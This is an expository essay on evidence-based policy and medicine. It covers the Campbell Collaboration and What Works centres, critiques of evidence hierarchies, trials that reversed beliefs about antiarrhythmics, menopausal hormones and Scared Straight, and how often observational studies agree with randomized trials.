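Social researchers were running trials before they had a movement. They took the movement's name from medicine, along with a ranking of evidence and a way of organizing reviews. Some of medicine's ideas had themselves come from social research. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had introduced the distinction between internal and external validity in 1957, and Gene Glass, an education researcher, had coined the word "meta-analysis" in 1976.

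The ranking changed little on its way into policy. Leigh, in *Evidence-based policy*, describes giving up a daily multivitamin after reading a review of randomized trials, and then asks why a minister deciding the future of a social program often has only anecdotes and case studies. Leigh, an economist who later entered the Australian parliament, proposed this hierarchy for policymakers:

| Rank | Evidence |
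|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic reviews of several randomized trials |
| 2 | High-quality randomized trials |
| 3 | Systematic reviews of natural experiments and before-and-after studies |
| 4 | Natural experiments, where circumstances such as a change in one state's law create the groups to compare |
| 5 | Before-and-after studies |
| 6 | Expert opinion and theoretical conjecture |

The bottom rank groups well-supported economic theory with an official's hunch, much as the medical pyramid groups physiology with expert opinion. Leigh calls such hierarchies "invariably imperfect" and adds that, other things being equal, policymakers should prefer studies that are recent, Australian and close to the policy in question.

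People who had worked on systematic reviews in medicine brought the method to public policy. According to NHS Wales' *The Campbell Collection*, 80 people, many of them from the Cochrane Collaboration, met in London in 1999 to discuss a similar body for social programs. The Campbell Collaboration was founded at a meeting in Philadelphia in 2000. It was named after Donald Campbell, who had called for an "experimenting society", but according to Cochrane, the two organizations share several founders, including Iain Chalmers. Robert Boruch, the Campbell Collaboration's first leader, told Viadero (2002) in *Campbell Collaboration Seeks To Firm Up ‘Soft Sciences’*, "We're trying to stand on the shoulders of the Cochrane Collaboration."

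Campbell adapted Cochrane's methods and requires its reviewers to declare their biases and draw funding from more than one source. Before this, social scientists had often just counted the studies for and against a program. They tended to conclude that the evidence was "inconsistent", even where pooling the results might have shown a clear effect, as it did for corticosteroids. The Global Family Research Project's *What Is the Campbell Collaboration* reports that Campbell's register contained more than 11,700 randomized and possibly randomized trials in social policy, education and crime.

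### From Blair to the What Works centres

Tony Blair's government, which took office in Britain in 1997, had promised to be guided by "what works". It set up a unit in the Cabinet Office to promote the use of evidence, and the unit's director of policy evaluation, Philip Davies, also helped to lead Campbell's work on education. Davies and Boruch (2001) introduced the new organization to doctors in a *British Medical Journal* editorial, *The Campbell Collaboration*, subtitled "Does for public policy what Cochrane does for health". A letter to the same journal, *Collaboration with the Campbell Collaboration*, pointed out that the education department had already paid for a center in London to review research on schools.

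Trials had a second wave of support under David Cameron's coalition government, which took office in 2010. In 2012 the Cabinet Office published *Test, Learn, Adapt*, a nine-step guide to running a randomized trial of a policy, beginning with the choice of two or more versions to compare. Two of its four authors, the doctor Ben Goldacre and the trials specialist David Torgerson, knew the method from health research. A year later the government launched the What Works Network, a group of centers that collect and produce evidence on subjects such as schools, policing and homelessness. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, was a model for the centers and a member of the network. In its five-year review, the What Works Network (2018) credited the centers with bringing to other professions the testing that people take for granted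 in medicine.

The United States built a similar institution for schools. Congress established the Institute of Education Sciences in 2002 and told it to use randomized trials wherever feasible. Its What Works Clearinghouse reviews studies of teaching programs against fixed standards and publishes its judgments, so that school principals do not have to appraise the research themselves. By 2000, Guyatt had similarly concluded that busy doctors should not have to appraise medical research themselves.

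The Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, which Baron founded in 2001, tried to influence the people who write laws and budgets. In 2004 it helped the White House budget office draft guidance that, for the first time, named well-conducted randomized trials as the strongest way to judge whether a program works. It later proposed the model for grants that depend on tiers of evidence. Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL) in 2003 to run trials in poor countries on questions such as how to get more children immunized. Baron credits J-PAL with transforming research on development aid within a decade.

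### The institutions in 2026

The British network has survived several changes of government but has lost some of its centers. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* counts 12 member organizations in 2026. The center for wellbeing closed in 2024 for lack of money, after no department had adopted wellbeing as its goal, and the Scottish center is also gone. Two centers concerned with children merged to form Foundations, which has since won ten more years of government funding, according to its *Impact Report 2025–2026* (2026). In January 2026 the government and a research council offered up to £15 million for a new center on local employment support.

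The network's secretariat, the Evaluation Task Force, is a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The Task Force (2026) reports that the share of major government projects with good evaluation plans rose from 8% in 2019 to over 34% in 2025. Nearly two-thirds still lacked such plans, after almost three decades of official support for finding out what works.

In the United States, the education institute nearly collapsed. *Rebuilding IES to amplify the impact of education research on student outcomes* (Bassok, Jackson and Kurlaender, 2026) recounts that the federal government canceled roughly $1 billion in education research funding in February 2025, and that most of the institute's staff lost their jobs. Congress nevertheless kept the institute's 2026 budget near its former level. *A Year After Deep Cuts* (Mahnken, 2026) describes some rehiring and a reform plan that the administration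 commissioned. The clearinghouse is still operating, and *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews* (Education Research Report, 2026) reported in February that the clearinghouse had completed 271 study reviews since October.

The Coalition closed in 2015, when its staff joined one of its funders, the Arnold Foundation. Baron has since relaunched it, and AGA's *Jon Baron* says it focuses mainly on state and local policy. J-PAL has seven regional offices, but J-PAL North America's *Building evidence, building impact* reports that in 2025 the movement lost funding and staff, and that beliefs and values often took precedence over evidence. Campbell remains small, and InfluenceWatch reports that its 2023 tax return showed revenue of about $2.8 million.

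### Does the ranking suit policy?

Some philosophers of science doubt that trials can be as useful in policy as in medicine, because medical trials rest on much other knowledge. Before the main trial of imatinib, a leukemia drug, researchers had shown in the laboratory that it stopped leukemic cells from multiplying and had tried daily doses from 25 to 1,000 milligrams on 83 patients. When they enrolled 1,106 patients in the main trial, they had good reason to expect a particular dose to help a particular kind of patient. Researchers can't first test a job-search program in a laboratory, so a good trial result is harder to interpret and to reproduce.

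Many policy questions are also not choices between two treatments. A government considering whether to allow imports of a foreign fruit has to work out which pests might come with it and how each could establish itself. Even if someone could run a trial of airport security, it would not show how terrorists would adapt once the measures became permanent. Critics who argue this way conclude that no single hierarchy of evidence suits every policy question. On this view, "evidence-based policy" amounts to the sound but familiar advice to use evidence.

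Parkhurst and Abeysinghe (2016), in *What Constitutes “Good” Evidence for Public Health and Social Policy-making?*, propose replacing the hierarchy of evidence with a test of appropriateness. They suggest that policymakers ask whether the evidence addresses all the concerns at stake, whether its categories and measurements serve the policy's goals, and whether it applies locally. If public acceptance matters, a good survey is the right evidence, and it should be judged by the standards of survey research. Even a good trial measures effects on only a few chosen outcomes. Giving trials priority therefore favors outcomes they can measure, such as deaths, over concerns such as liberty or fairness. Parkhurst and Abeysinghe regard this as a political position presented as a technical one.

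Srinivasa Vittal Katikireddi, a public health researcher, replied that their proposal swaps one set of norms for another, and that governments often have no settled goals against which to judge what is appropriate. Parkhurst and Abeysinghe partly concede this weakness, but answer that their test at least forces people to state the goals. The test also gives little help when two studies of the same effect disagree, which is the problem that hierarchies address. The better medical rankings already vary with the question, as the Oxford table does for treatment and prognosis, so the objection to rankings applies mainly to using a single one for every kind of question.

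The political scientist Paul Cairney argues that the difficulty is political, because evidence can reduce uncertainty about what a policy will do but cannot settle what the problem is or whose interests should count. In welfare reform, for example, a trial can show that job-search programs raise earnings more than remedial classes do, but not whether a mother of small children should have to work.

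Advocates of trials mostly accept this. Davies told Viadero in 2002 that he was not "naive enough" to expect governments to give up their treasured beliefs. He said researchers could report what works, and politicians could ignore it and see whether voters re-elected them. Boruch agreed that trials need qualitative research to show what happens inside a program, and admitted that Campbell had not yet worked out how to combine the two.

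Leigh defends randomized trials more combatively, arguing that governments seldom consider anything as radical as abolishing schools. They more often choose between options that a trial can compare, such as job training and wage subsidies for unemployed young people. Not every evaluation should be a randomized trial, since trials may miss what happens when a small program expands to a whole country. But Leigh estimated, from a rough count of search results on government websites, that fewer than 1% of Australian government evaluations were randomized, which left plenty of room for more. Some people find it unfair to allocate help by lottery. Leigh answers them with the sociologist Adam Gamoran's argument that a trial is unethical if you know the program works, but that not running one is unethical if you don't know.

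## Randomized trials that overturned confident beliefs

Gamoran's argument depends on people recognizing when they don't know what works, which is hard when the experts agree. The best case for ranking randomized trials above other evidence comes from treatments and programs that well-informed people trusted until somebody tested them. They trusted a group of heart drugs because the mechanism was plausible, hormones after menopause because many observational studies supported them, and two programs meant to keep young people out of crime because they fit common sense.

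### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. By the 1980s, studies had shown that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die, regardless of how well their hearts pumped. Many of the deaths were sudden and caused by abnormal heart rhythms. Cardiologists therefore expected that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would save lives.

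Encainide and flecainide did suppress extra heartbeats. The FDA had approved both drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms) and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes a large marketing campaign whose advertisements played down the drugs' known tendency to cause new arrhythmias. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them, according to the manufacturers. Yet Maloney points out that no data supported routinely giving such drugs to patients who had frequent extra beats but only brief runs of abnormal rhythm.

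The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which a US government institute sponsored, was meant to fill that gap. The investigators recruited heart attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo. This design favored the drugs, since every randomized patient had already responded on the surrogate outcome. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

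| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or nonfatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

That is about one extra death for every 22 patients on the drugs. The result surprised the board monitoring the trial's safety, and the investigators stopped both drugs. They kept testing a third drug, moricizine, in a follow-up trial, but stopped it too after an excess of cardiac deaths in the first two weeks (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

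A doctor in ordinary practice had little chance of noticing the harm. Among 20 such patients, an average of 1.5 would have died within ten months on one of the drugs, compared with 0.6 on placebo, and a doctor would have expected some heart attack survivors to die on any treatment. Nonfatal warning signs, such as fainting and heart failure, were about as common on placebo as on the drugs.

The reasoning behind the drugs was incomplete. Extra beats may be partly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them leaves the damage in place. Doctors also knew that the drugs could provoke a fatal rhythm, but they could not work out from the mechanisms alone which effect would matter more. Using extra beats as a surrogate could also lead doctors to underestimate a drug. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another class of heart drug, improved survival in similar patients, apparently for reasons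 unrelated to the extra beats.

A small trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how a surrogate outcome can distract researchers from deaths in their own data. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. Among the patients with heart recordings at six weeks, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic drug and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

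*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended the larger trial's result to conditions the trial never covered, such as diseases of the heart muscle in people who have not had a heart attack.

### Hormones after menopause

Doctors prescribe estrogen, alone or with the hormone progestin, for hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause. By the early 1990s, many also hoped it would prevent heart disease in healthy women. American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. The same article cites a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies in which the relative risk of coronary heart disease was 0.70 for women on estrogen alone and 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84) for women on both hormones. Hormones also improved cholesterol levels, and experiments on other primates suggested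 that they protected against heart disease.

The first contrary result came from a trial of 2,763 women with heart disease. The two hormones had no overall effect on further heart disease, and the risk appeared to rise in the first year. Some researchers speculated that any early harm was limited to women who were already ill.

*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative, 2002) describes a blinded trial at 40 American centers. Researchers randomly assigned 16,608 mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79 to a daily pill of estrogen plus progestin or a placebo, and planned to follow them for eight and a half years. They stopped after an average of 5.2 years because breast cancers had passed a limit set in advance and the overall balance of outcomes favored placebo.

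Rates in the table below are numbers of women per 10,000 person-years (one person-year is one woman followed for one year). A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, and 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Hormones | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85) |
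| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 | 2.13 (1.39 to 3.25) |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | 1.26 (1.00 to 1.59) |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 | 0.63 (0.43 to 0.92) |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | 0.66 (0.45 to 0.98) |
| Death from any cause | 52 | 53 | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.18) |

Hormones led to 19 extra events per 10,000 person-years on an index that combined the main harms and benefits. A woman with severe symptoms might accept that added risk, about 1 in 500 a year, for relief. But if a million healthy women took the pills as prevention, they would have about 1,900 extra events a year.

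The trial is stronger evidence against the claim that hormones protect the heart than for the claim that they damage it. The investigators had examined the data repeatedly as they came in, which makes chance findings more likely. When they widened the confidence interval for heart disease to allow for this, it ran from 0.85 to 1.97. That range includes 1, meaning no effect, but excludes the reduction of about a third that the observational studies had suggested. Cholesterol was a misleading indicator here, much as heart rhythm had been. Compared with placebo, hormones lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol by 12.7% and raised "good" HDL cholesterol by 7.3%, but heart disease went up.

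The trial had flaws. About 40% of the women in each group stopped taking their pills at some point, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups. The blinding was also uneven, because clinic gynecologists had to learn the assignments of 3,444 women on hormones but only 548 on placebo to manage bleeding.

#### Age and time since menopause

The women in the trial were 63 on average, and many were long past menopause, while women in the observational studies had often started hormones around menopause. This difference in timing may explain part of the disagreement. So may confounding, since women who chose hormones tended to be healthier to begin with.

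*Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2007) pooled the trial with a sister trial of estrogen alone, which enrolled 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, and grouped the women in both trials by time since menopause.

| Years since menopause | Hazard ratio for heart disease (95% confidence interval) | Difference per 10,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.16) | 6 fewer cases |
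| 10 to 19 | 1.10 (0.84 to 1.45) | 4 more |
| 20 or more | 1.28 (1.03 to 1.58) | 17 more |

Chance alone would produce a trend this strong about 2% of the time, but the investigators had set a stricter threshold and did not count it as statistically significant. The trend by age was weaker. NEJM Clinician adds that the pattern came mainly from the trial of estrogen alone, so it is weaker evidence about the combined pill. Strokes increased by about 9 per 10,000 person-years regardless of how long ago the women had reached menopause.

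The proposed explanation, called the timing hypothesis, is that hormones may protect healthy arteries but harm arteries that are already diseased. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* finds this biologically plausible, citing primate research and scans that showed less calcium in the coronary arteries of women in their fifties who took estrogen. But it also reports a four-year trial in newly menopausal women that found no significant difference in coronary calcium or artery wall thickness. The hypothesis may well be right, but at present it depends on a mechanism, surrogate outcomes and a comparison of subgroups, and the first two also supported the belief that the 2002 trial overturned.

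#### The 2025 change to the warnings

Hormone products for menopause had long carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. On November 10, 2025, the federal health department announced that the FDA was starting to remove it, after what the department called two decades of "fear and misinformation" (HHS, 2025). Perrone (2025) reported in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that the change covers more than 20 pills, patches and creams. According to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Removes Black Boxed Warning From Hormone Therapies for Menopause*, the warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia are being removed, but estrogen-only products will keep one about cancer of the womb lining.

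The FDA decided to remove boxed warnings from menopause hormone therapies on the recommendation of an expert panel it convened in July (Eglovitch, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*, 2025). The agency argued that randomized studies show fewer deaths and fractures among women who start hormones before 60 or within ten years of menopause (Dermatology Times, 2025). Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that tens of millions of women had missed out on "life-changing and long-term health benefits" (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Pulls Warning Labels From Hormone Replacement Therapies*, 2025). The consumer group Public Citizen replied that the drugs' risks are well documented and that the decision was the opposite of the "gold-standard science" the government claimed for it (ConsumerAffairs, *FDA removes black box warning from menopause hormone therapy*). Perrone reports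 that some doctors thought the process was flawed.

The 2007 reanalysis offers some evidence for each side. It supports advising a woman of 52 differently from a woman of 72, which a single warning for everyone did badly. Among women in their fifties, deaths were also about 30% less frequent on hormones, though the trend across ages fell just short of conventional significance. But the higher risk of stroke did not vary significantly with age. Even if the warning overstated the danger for younger women, the reanalysis did not support the 1990s belief that healthy women in general should take hormones to protect their hearts.

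### Keeping young people out of crime

In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician who also taught social ethics, began the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts. He hoped that a steady adult friend could keep boys from becoming criminals. Researchers matched 506 boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would have a counselor.

*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* likens the program to present-day mentoring and reports that follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. Thirty years after the program, when the men were about 47, those from the treated group were more likely than the controls to have committed at least two crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have high blood pressure or heart trouble. They also had less prestigious jobs and were more likely to have died early.

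This is weaker evidence of harm than the heart-drug trial provided. The researchers examined many outcomes, so a few differences might have arisen by chance, and the first two follow-ups had found no harm. The evidence against a benefit is much stronger, since none of the three follow-ups found less crime among the boys who had counselors.

Scared Straight programs take teenagers into prisons, where inmates tell them what life there is like, on the commonsense theory that fear will deter them. A television documentary in the late 1970s made the idea famous by reporting that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after a visit. But the film had no comparison group, and three months is a short time. Adults also tend to send teenagers to such programs when their behavior is at its worst, and many would have improved anyway.

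*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine American experiments with 946 participants aged 14 to 20. The pooled results showed that the programs multiplied the odds of offending by between 1.6 and 1.7, according to MMU PERU's *Scared Straight programmes*. If 30% of similar teenagers would offend without a prison visit, 41% or 42% would offend with one. The experiments averaged only about 105 participants each, so pooling them mattered, as it had for trials of corticosteroids before premature birth.

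The finding held when Petrosino and colleagues left out studies with methodological problems. Without one study that had poor randomization, the odds ratio (the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other) was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 2.11. Without another that had lost many participants, it was 1.96 (1.25 to 3.08), and without both it was 1.68 (1.10 to 2.58). The reviewers concluded that such programs do more harm than doing nothing, and that any agency still allowing them must evaluate them rigorously.

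### How often trials reverse accepted practice

Critics of the hierarchy could answer that these cases are famous because they were surprising. Several surveys have tried to systematically count medical reversals, meaning cases in which a study finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser form of care.

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested an established one. Among the 363, 146 reversed the established practice, 138 reaffirmed it by finding it better than a lesser alternative, and 79 were inconclusive.

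*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered later years of the same journal and 15 years of *JAMA* and the *Lancet*. It found 3,017 randomized trials of medical practices, 1,644 of which tested established practices. The initial count was 415 reversals, but systematic reviews contradicted 19 of them, leaving 396. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* similarly counted reversals in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

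| Survey | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share of those tests | Share of all tests, including new practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 363 | 146 | 40% | 11% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% | 13% |
| Cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% | 4% |

The first of these figures, 40%, is a share of 363 published tests, and doctors do thousands of things those tests did not cover. People have often misread it as a share of all medical practice. Fierce Healthcare's *146 existing medical interventions that don't work*, for example, quotes a statement that 40% of "current medical practice" offered no benefit.

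The share of trials that overturn an established practice can be far above or below the share of established practices that are useless. Suppose doctors use 1,000 established practices, of which 100 are useless. Researchers mostly test what they already doubt, so they run trials of 60 of the useless practices and only 90 of the 900 useful ones. If every trial gives the right answer, 60 of the 150 trials, or 40%, will be reversals, although only 10% of practices are useless. Now suppose that 600 of the 1,000 are useless, but doctors are so attached to them that researchers manage to test only 60, along with 90 of the 400 useful ones. The share of reversals is again 40%, although 60% of practices are useless.

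There are reasons to expect the first kind of distortion. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of medical evidence, told Ipaktchian (2012) that many of the practices that fail such tests had entered medicine long ago with little or no evidence. Researchers seldom run trials of practices with obvious effects. Editors may also favor trials that overturn accepted practice over those that confirm it, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' choices could have affected their list. The second kind of distortion is also possible, because it is hard to run a trial of a practice that doctors and patients refuse to go without.

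The counts also depend on what qualifies as a reversal. Herrera-Perez and colleagues generally included trials in which a practice failed to show a statistically significant advantage, which is different from showing that it has none. One example is a trial of yearly mammograms in 160,921 women in their forties. The relative risk of dying from breast cancer was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.04), which is consistent with no benefit but also with a one-third reduction in deaths from the disease. Another example, on the sleeping pill zopiclone, rests on a trial with 46 patients. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals (53%). The rest had either inconclusive reviews or none.

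A count of trials can also include the same practice more than once. For example, bypass surgery on a beating heart appears twice among the 20 reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail, because two trials tested it.

Estimating how often untested practices fail would require a good trial of each practice in a random sample of everything doctors do, which none of the surveys attempted. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) accordingly treats contradicted and unproven practices as separate categories. Prescribing encainide for extra heartbeats after a heart attack was an unproven practice until April 1989, when it became a contradicted one and doctors had a reason to stop. Before then, they had no reversal rate from which to judge how worried to be.

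## Observational studies and how often they agree with trials

In one famous case, observational studies misled doctors about hormones and heart disease. To estimate how often such studies go wrong, researchers have compared the results of trials and observational studies that addressed the same questions.

### Agreement on average

Researchers usually compare the two kinds of study using a ratio of ratios. If a drug's relative risk of death is 0.77 in trials and 0.70 in observational studies, the ratio of ratios is 0.77 divided by 0.70, or 1.10. A value of 1 means agreement, and a value above 1 means the trials found less benefit.

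The Cochrane review *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Anglemyer, Horvath and Bero, 2014) pooled 14 earlier comparisons and found an average ratio of 1.08 between trial and observational estimates (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.22). Eleven of the 14 had found no significant difference. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) updated the review under the same title with 34 comparisons and again got 1.08, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.15. Trials may find slightly less benefit, but a gap of 8% would seldom change a decision. The reviewers rated their result as low-certainty under GRADE because many of the comparisons had flaws and their results varied widely for no known reason.

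Observational studies can agree with trials on average and still be badly wrong about individual treatments. Suppose they give an odds ratio twice as high as the trials for one drug and half as high for another. The two errors cancel in the average, but a doctor who relied on the observational studies would be misled about both drugs. Average agreement is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears to GRADE, which starts observational evidence two levels below trials.

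Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, looked for such errors in 346 questions about drugs. They divided the nonrandomized odds ratio by the randomized one, the reverse of the earlier calculation, and the average was 0.95 (0.89 to 1.02), again close to agreement. Yet in 35% of the questions, one kind of study gave an odds ratio at least twice as favorable as the other. The nonrandomized studies were more favorable in 65 of these questions and the trials in 56, so the differences mostly canceled out in the average.

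Some of this disagreement is due to chance, since half the questions had three trials or fewer, many of them small. In 54 questions (15.6%), the disagreement was larger than chance would readily explain. If observational studies and trials always measured the same effect, chance would have produced a disagreement that large in about 17. The two also led to different statistical conclusions in 37.6% of the questions, usually because one showed a clear benefit and the other was inconclusive, and they directly contradicted each other in only four.

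When the two disagree, the trial is not always right, because it may have enrolled different patients or had flaws of its own. But a doctor with only observational studies can't tell whether the question at hand is one of the 54, which is a reason to rank trials higher even if observational studies have no consistent bias.

Some of the nonrandomized studies were experiments in which researchers controlled the treatment but let doctors or patients choose who got it, or used a method that fell short of true randomization. These experiments exaggerated benefits compared with trials (0.81, 0.68 to 0.97), while studies of ordinary practice did not (0.98, 0.87 to 1.06). This finding fits the ranking less well, because it suggests that an experiment without random assignment may be less reliable than observing ordinary practice.

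### Designing an observational study like a trial

Some errors in observational research come from the design and are avoidable. Since the 2010s many researchers have used a method called target trial emulation, in which they plan the study as an imitation of a trial:

1. They write the protocol of the trial they would run if they could, including who may join, which treatments it compares and which outcome it counts.
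2. They search health records for people who met the entry rules on a particular date.
3. They put each person in a group according to the treatment that person started on that date, and count outcomes in both groups from then on.
4. They adjust for recorded differences. A common way is to match people on the propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with their characteristics would get the treatment.
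5. They analyze the results as they would in the trial.

The third step prevents immortal time bias, which is an easy mistake to make. Imagine a useless drug for a disease that kills 10% of patients each year. A thousand patients start the drug and a thousand don't, and after two years 190 in each group have died. A researcher counts as "users" only those who took the drug for a full year. The 100 who died in the first year are excluded, leaving 900 users, of whom 90 died in the second year. Mortality is now 10% among users and 19% among non-users, so the drug seems to nearly halve it. Epidemiologists call the first year "immortal time" because nobody could die during it and still count as a user.

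*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which Swedish researchers imitated a trial called IDEAL and, like the trial, found almost no difference in mortality. When they analyzed the same records with traditional methods that allowed this kind of error, the association reversed. Better design also helped explain conflicting findings on hormones. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed a large study of American nurses as if it were a trial, and found that its conflict with the 2002 result came largely from differences in timing and length of follow-up.

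The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested the approach on 32 drug trials. The team chose trials that seemed possible to imitate using American insurance records, registered each plan before looking at outcomes, and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics (Wang and Schneeweiss, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). The table shows four of the results, each comparing the rate of the trial's main outcome on the drug with the rate on the alternative.

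| Trial | Condition | Records, unadjusted | Records, adjusted | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

In the first two cases, adjustment brought the answer much closer to the trial's. In IMPACT, the records pointed to harm and the trial to benefit, and neither confidence interval included 1. One possible reason is that patients had to stop their usual medication when they joined the trial, which may have made some of them worse for a while. Insurance records of ordinary care can't reproduce this interruption. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, a follow-up analysis, attributes much of the disagreement to this and two other features: treatment that began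 in the hospital, where the records didn't capture it, and drugs that took a long time to work.

Across all 32 trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82 (0.64 to 0.91), where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16, although the team sorted the trials into these groups only afterwards. For two of the trials, the team registered its plans and finished its analysis before the trial's results were public, and both results later agreed with the team's predictions.

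The team had picked these trials as suitable. Wang, Tang and colleagues gathered 106 pairs of emulations and trials from many research groups, nearly all of them concerning drugs. The correlation between the emulations' results and the trials' was only 0.58 (0.43 to 0.69), though it rose to 0.83 for close emulations. Even a perfect emulation cannot adjust for a difference that the records omit.

### LaLonde's test of job training

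In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, the economist LaLonde (1986) had run a similar test using MDRC's trial of subsidized jobs. He kept the people who had been given jobs but replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys. He then checked whether the usual statistical adjustments could recover the trial's result, a gain in yearly earnings of about $886 for men and $851 for women.

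Statistical adjustment mostly failed to reproduce the trial's result. The surveyed men had earned an average of $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, while men in the program had earned about $3,000. After adjustment, many estimates still showed large losses from a program that had raised earnings. The estimates also varied widely from one method to the next, and the standard checks of how well a model fits the data did little to identify the better methods.

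Imbens and Xu (2024) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba returned to the data in 1999, selecting men whose 1974 earnings were also known. After discarding survey members who did not resemble anyone in the program, they came close to the trial's estimate of $1,794 for the selected men. Imbens and Xu confirm that many modern methods give similar answers once the groups overlap in this way.

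Similar answers can still be wrong, so Imbens and Xu also ran placebo tests, using the same methods to estimate the program's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The true effect must be zero, but the estimates were generally inconsistent with zero. The groups evidently still differed in some unrecorded way, and the close match for later earnings may be partly luck.

Later comparisons of this kind, known as within-study comparisons, have had mixed results. In 2003 Steven Glazerman and colleagues reviewed 12 such comparisons from welfare and job programs. The adjusted observational estimates sometimes came close to the trial results but often differed by enough to matter for policy, and no combination of methods reliably removed the error.

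### Natural experiments

Another approach is to look for an event that divided people almost as a trial would. The American draft lottery during the Vietnam War is an example. Officials drew birth dates at random, and men with low numbers were more likely to be called up. Comparing veterans with non-veterans would be misleading, since many veterans had volunteered. In 1990 the economist Joshua Angrist instead compared men by lottery number:

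1. Among white men born in 1950, those with low numbers earned about $436 less in 1981 than those with high numbers.
2. They were also about 16 percentage points more likely to have served.
3. If the lottery affected earnings only through military service, that small group must account for the whole gap. Dividing $436 by 0.159 gives a loss of about $2,740 for each man who served because of the lottery.

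The calculation is valid only if the assumption in the third step holds. It may not, because some men stayed in college to avoid the draft, and the extra education could also have affected their earnings.

A cutoff can serve the same purpose. If a scholarship goes to everyone who scores 80 or more, students who score 79 and 80 are nearly alike, and comparing them shows what the scholarship does for students near the cutoff. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In 2018, Duncan Chaplin and colleagues compared 15 such studies with trials and found an average difference of less than 0.01 standard deviations, with more scatter among the smaller studies. These studies matched trials much more closely than statistical adjustment did in job training, probably because the researchers knew exactly how people were assigned to each group.

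### Smoking and lung cancer

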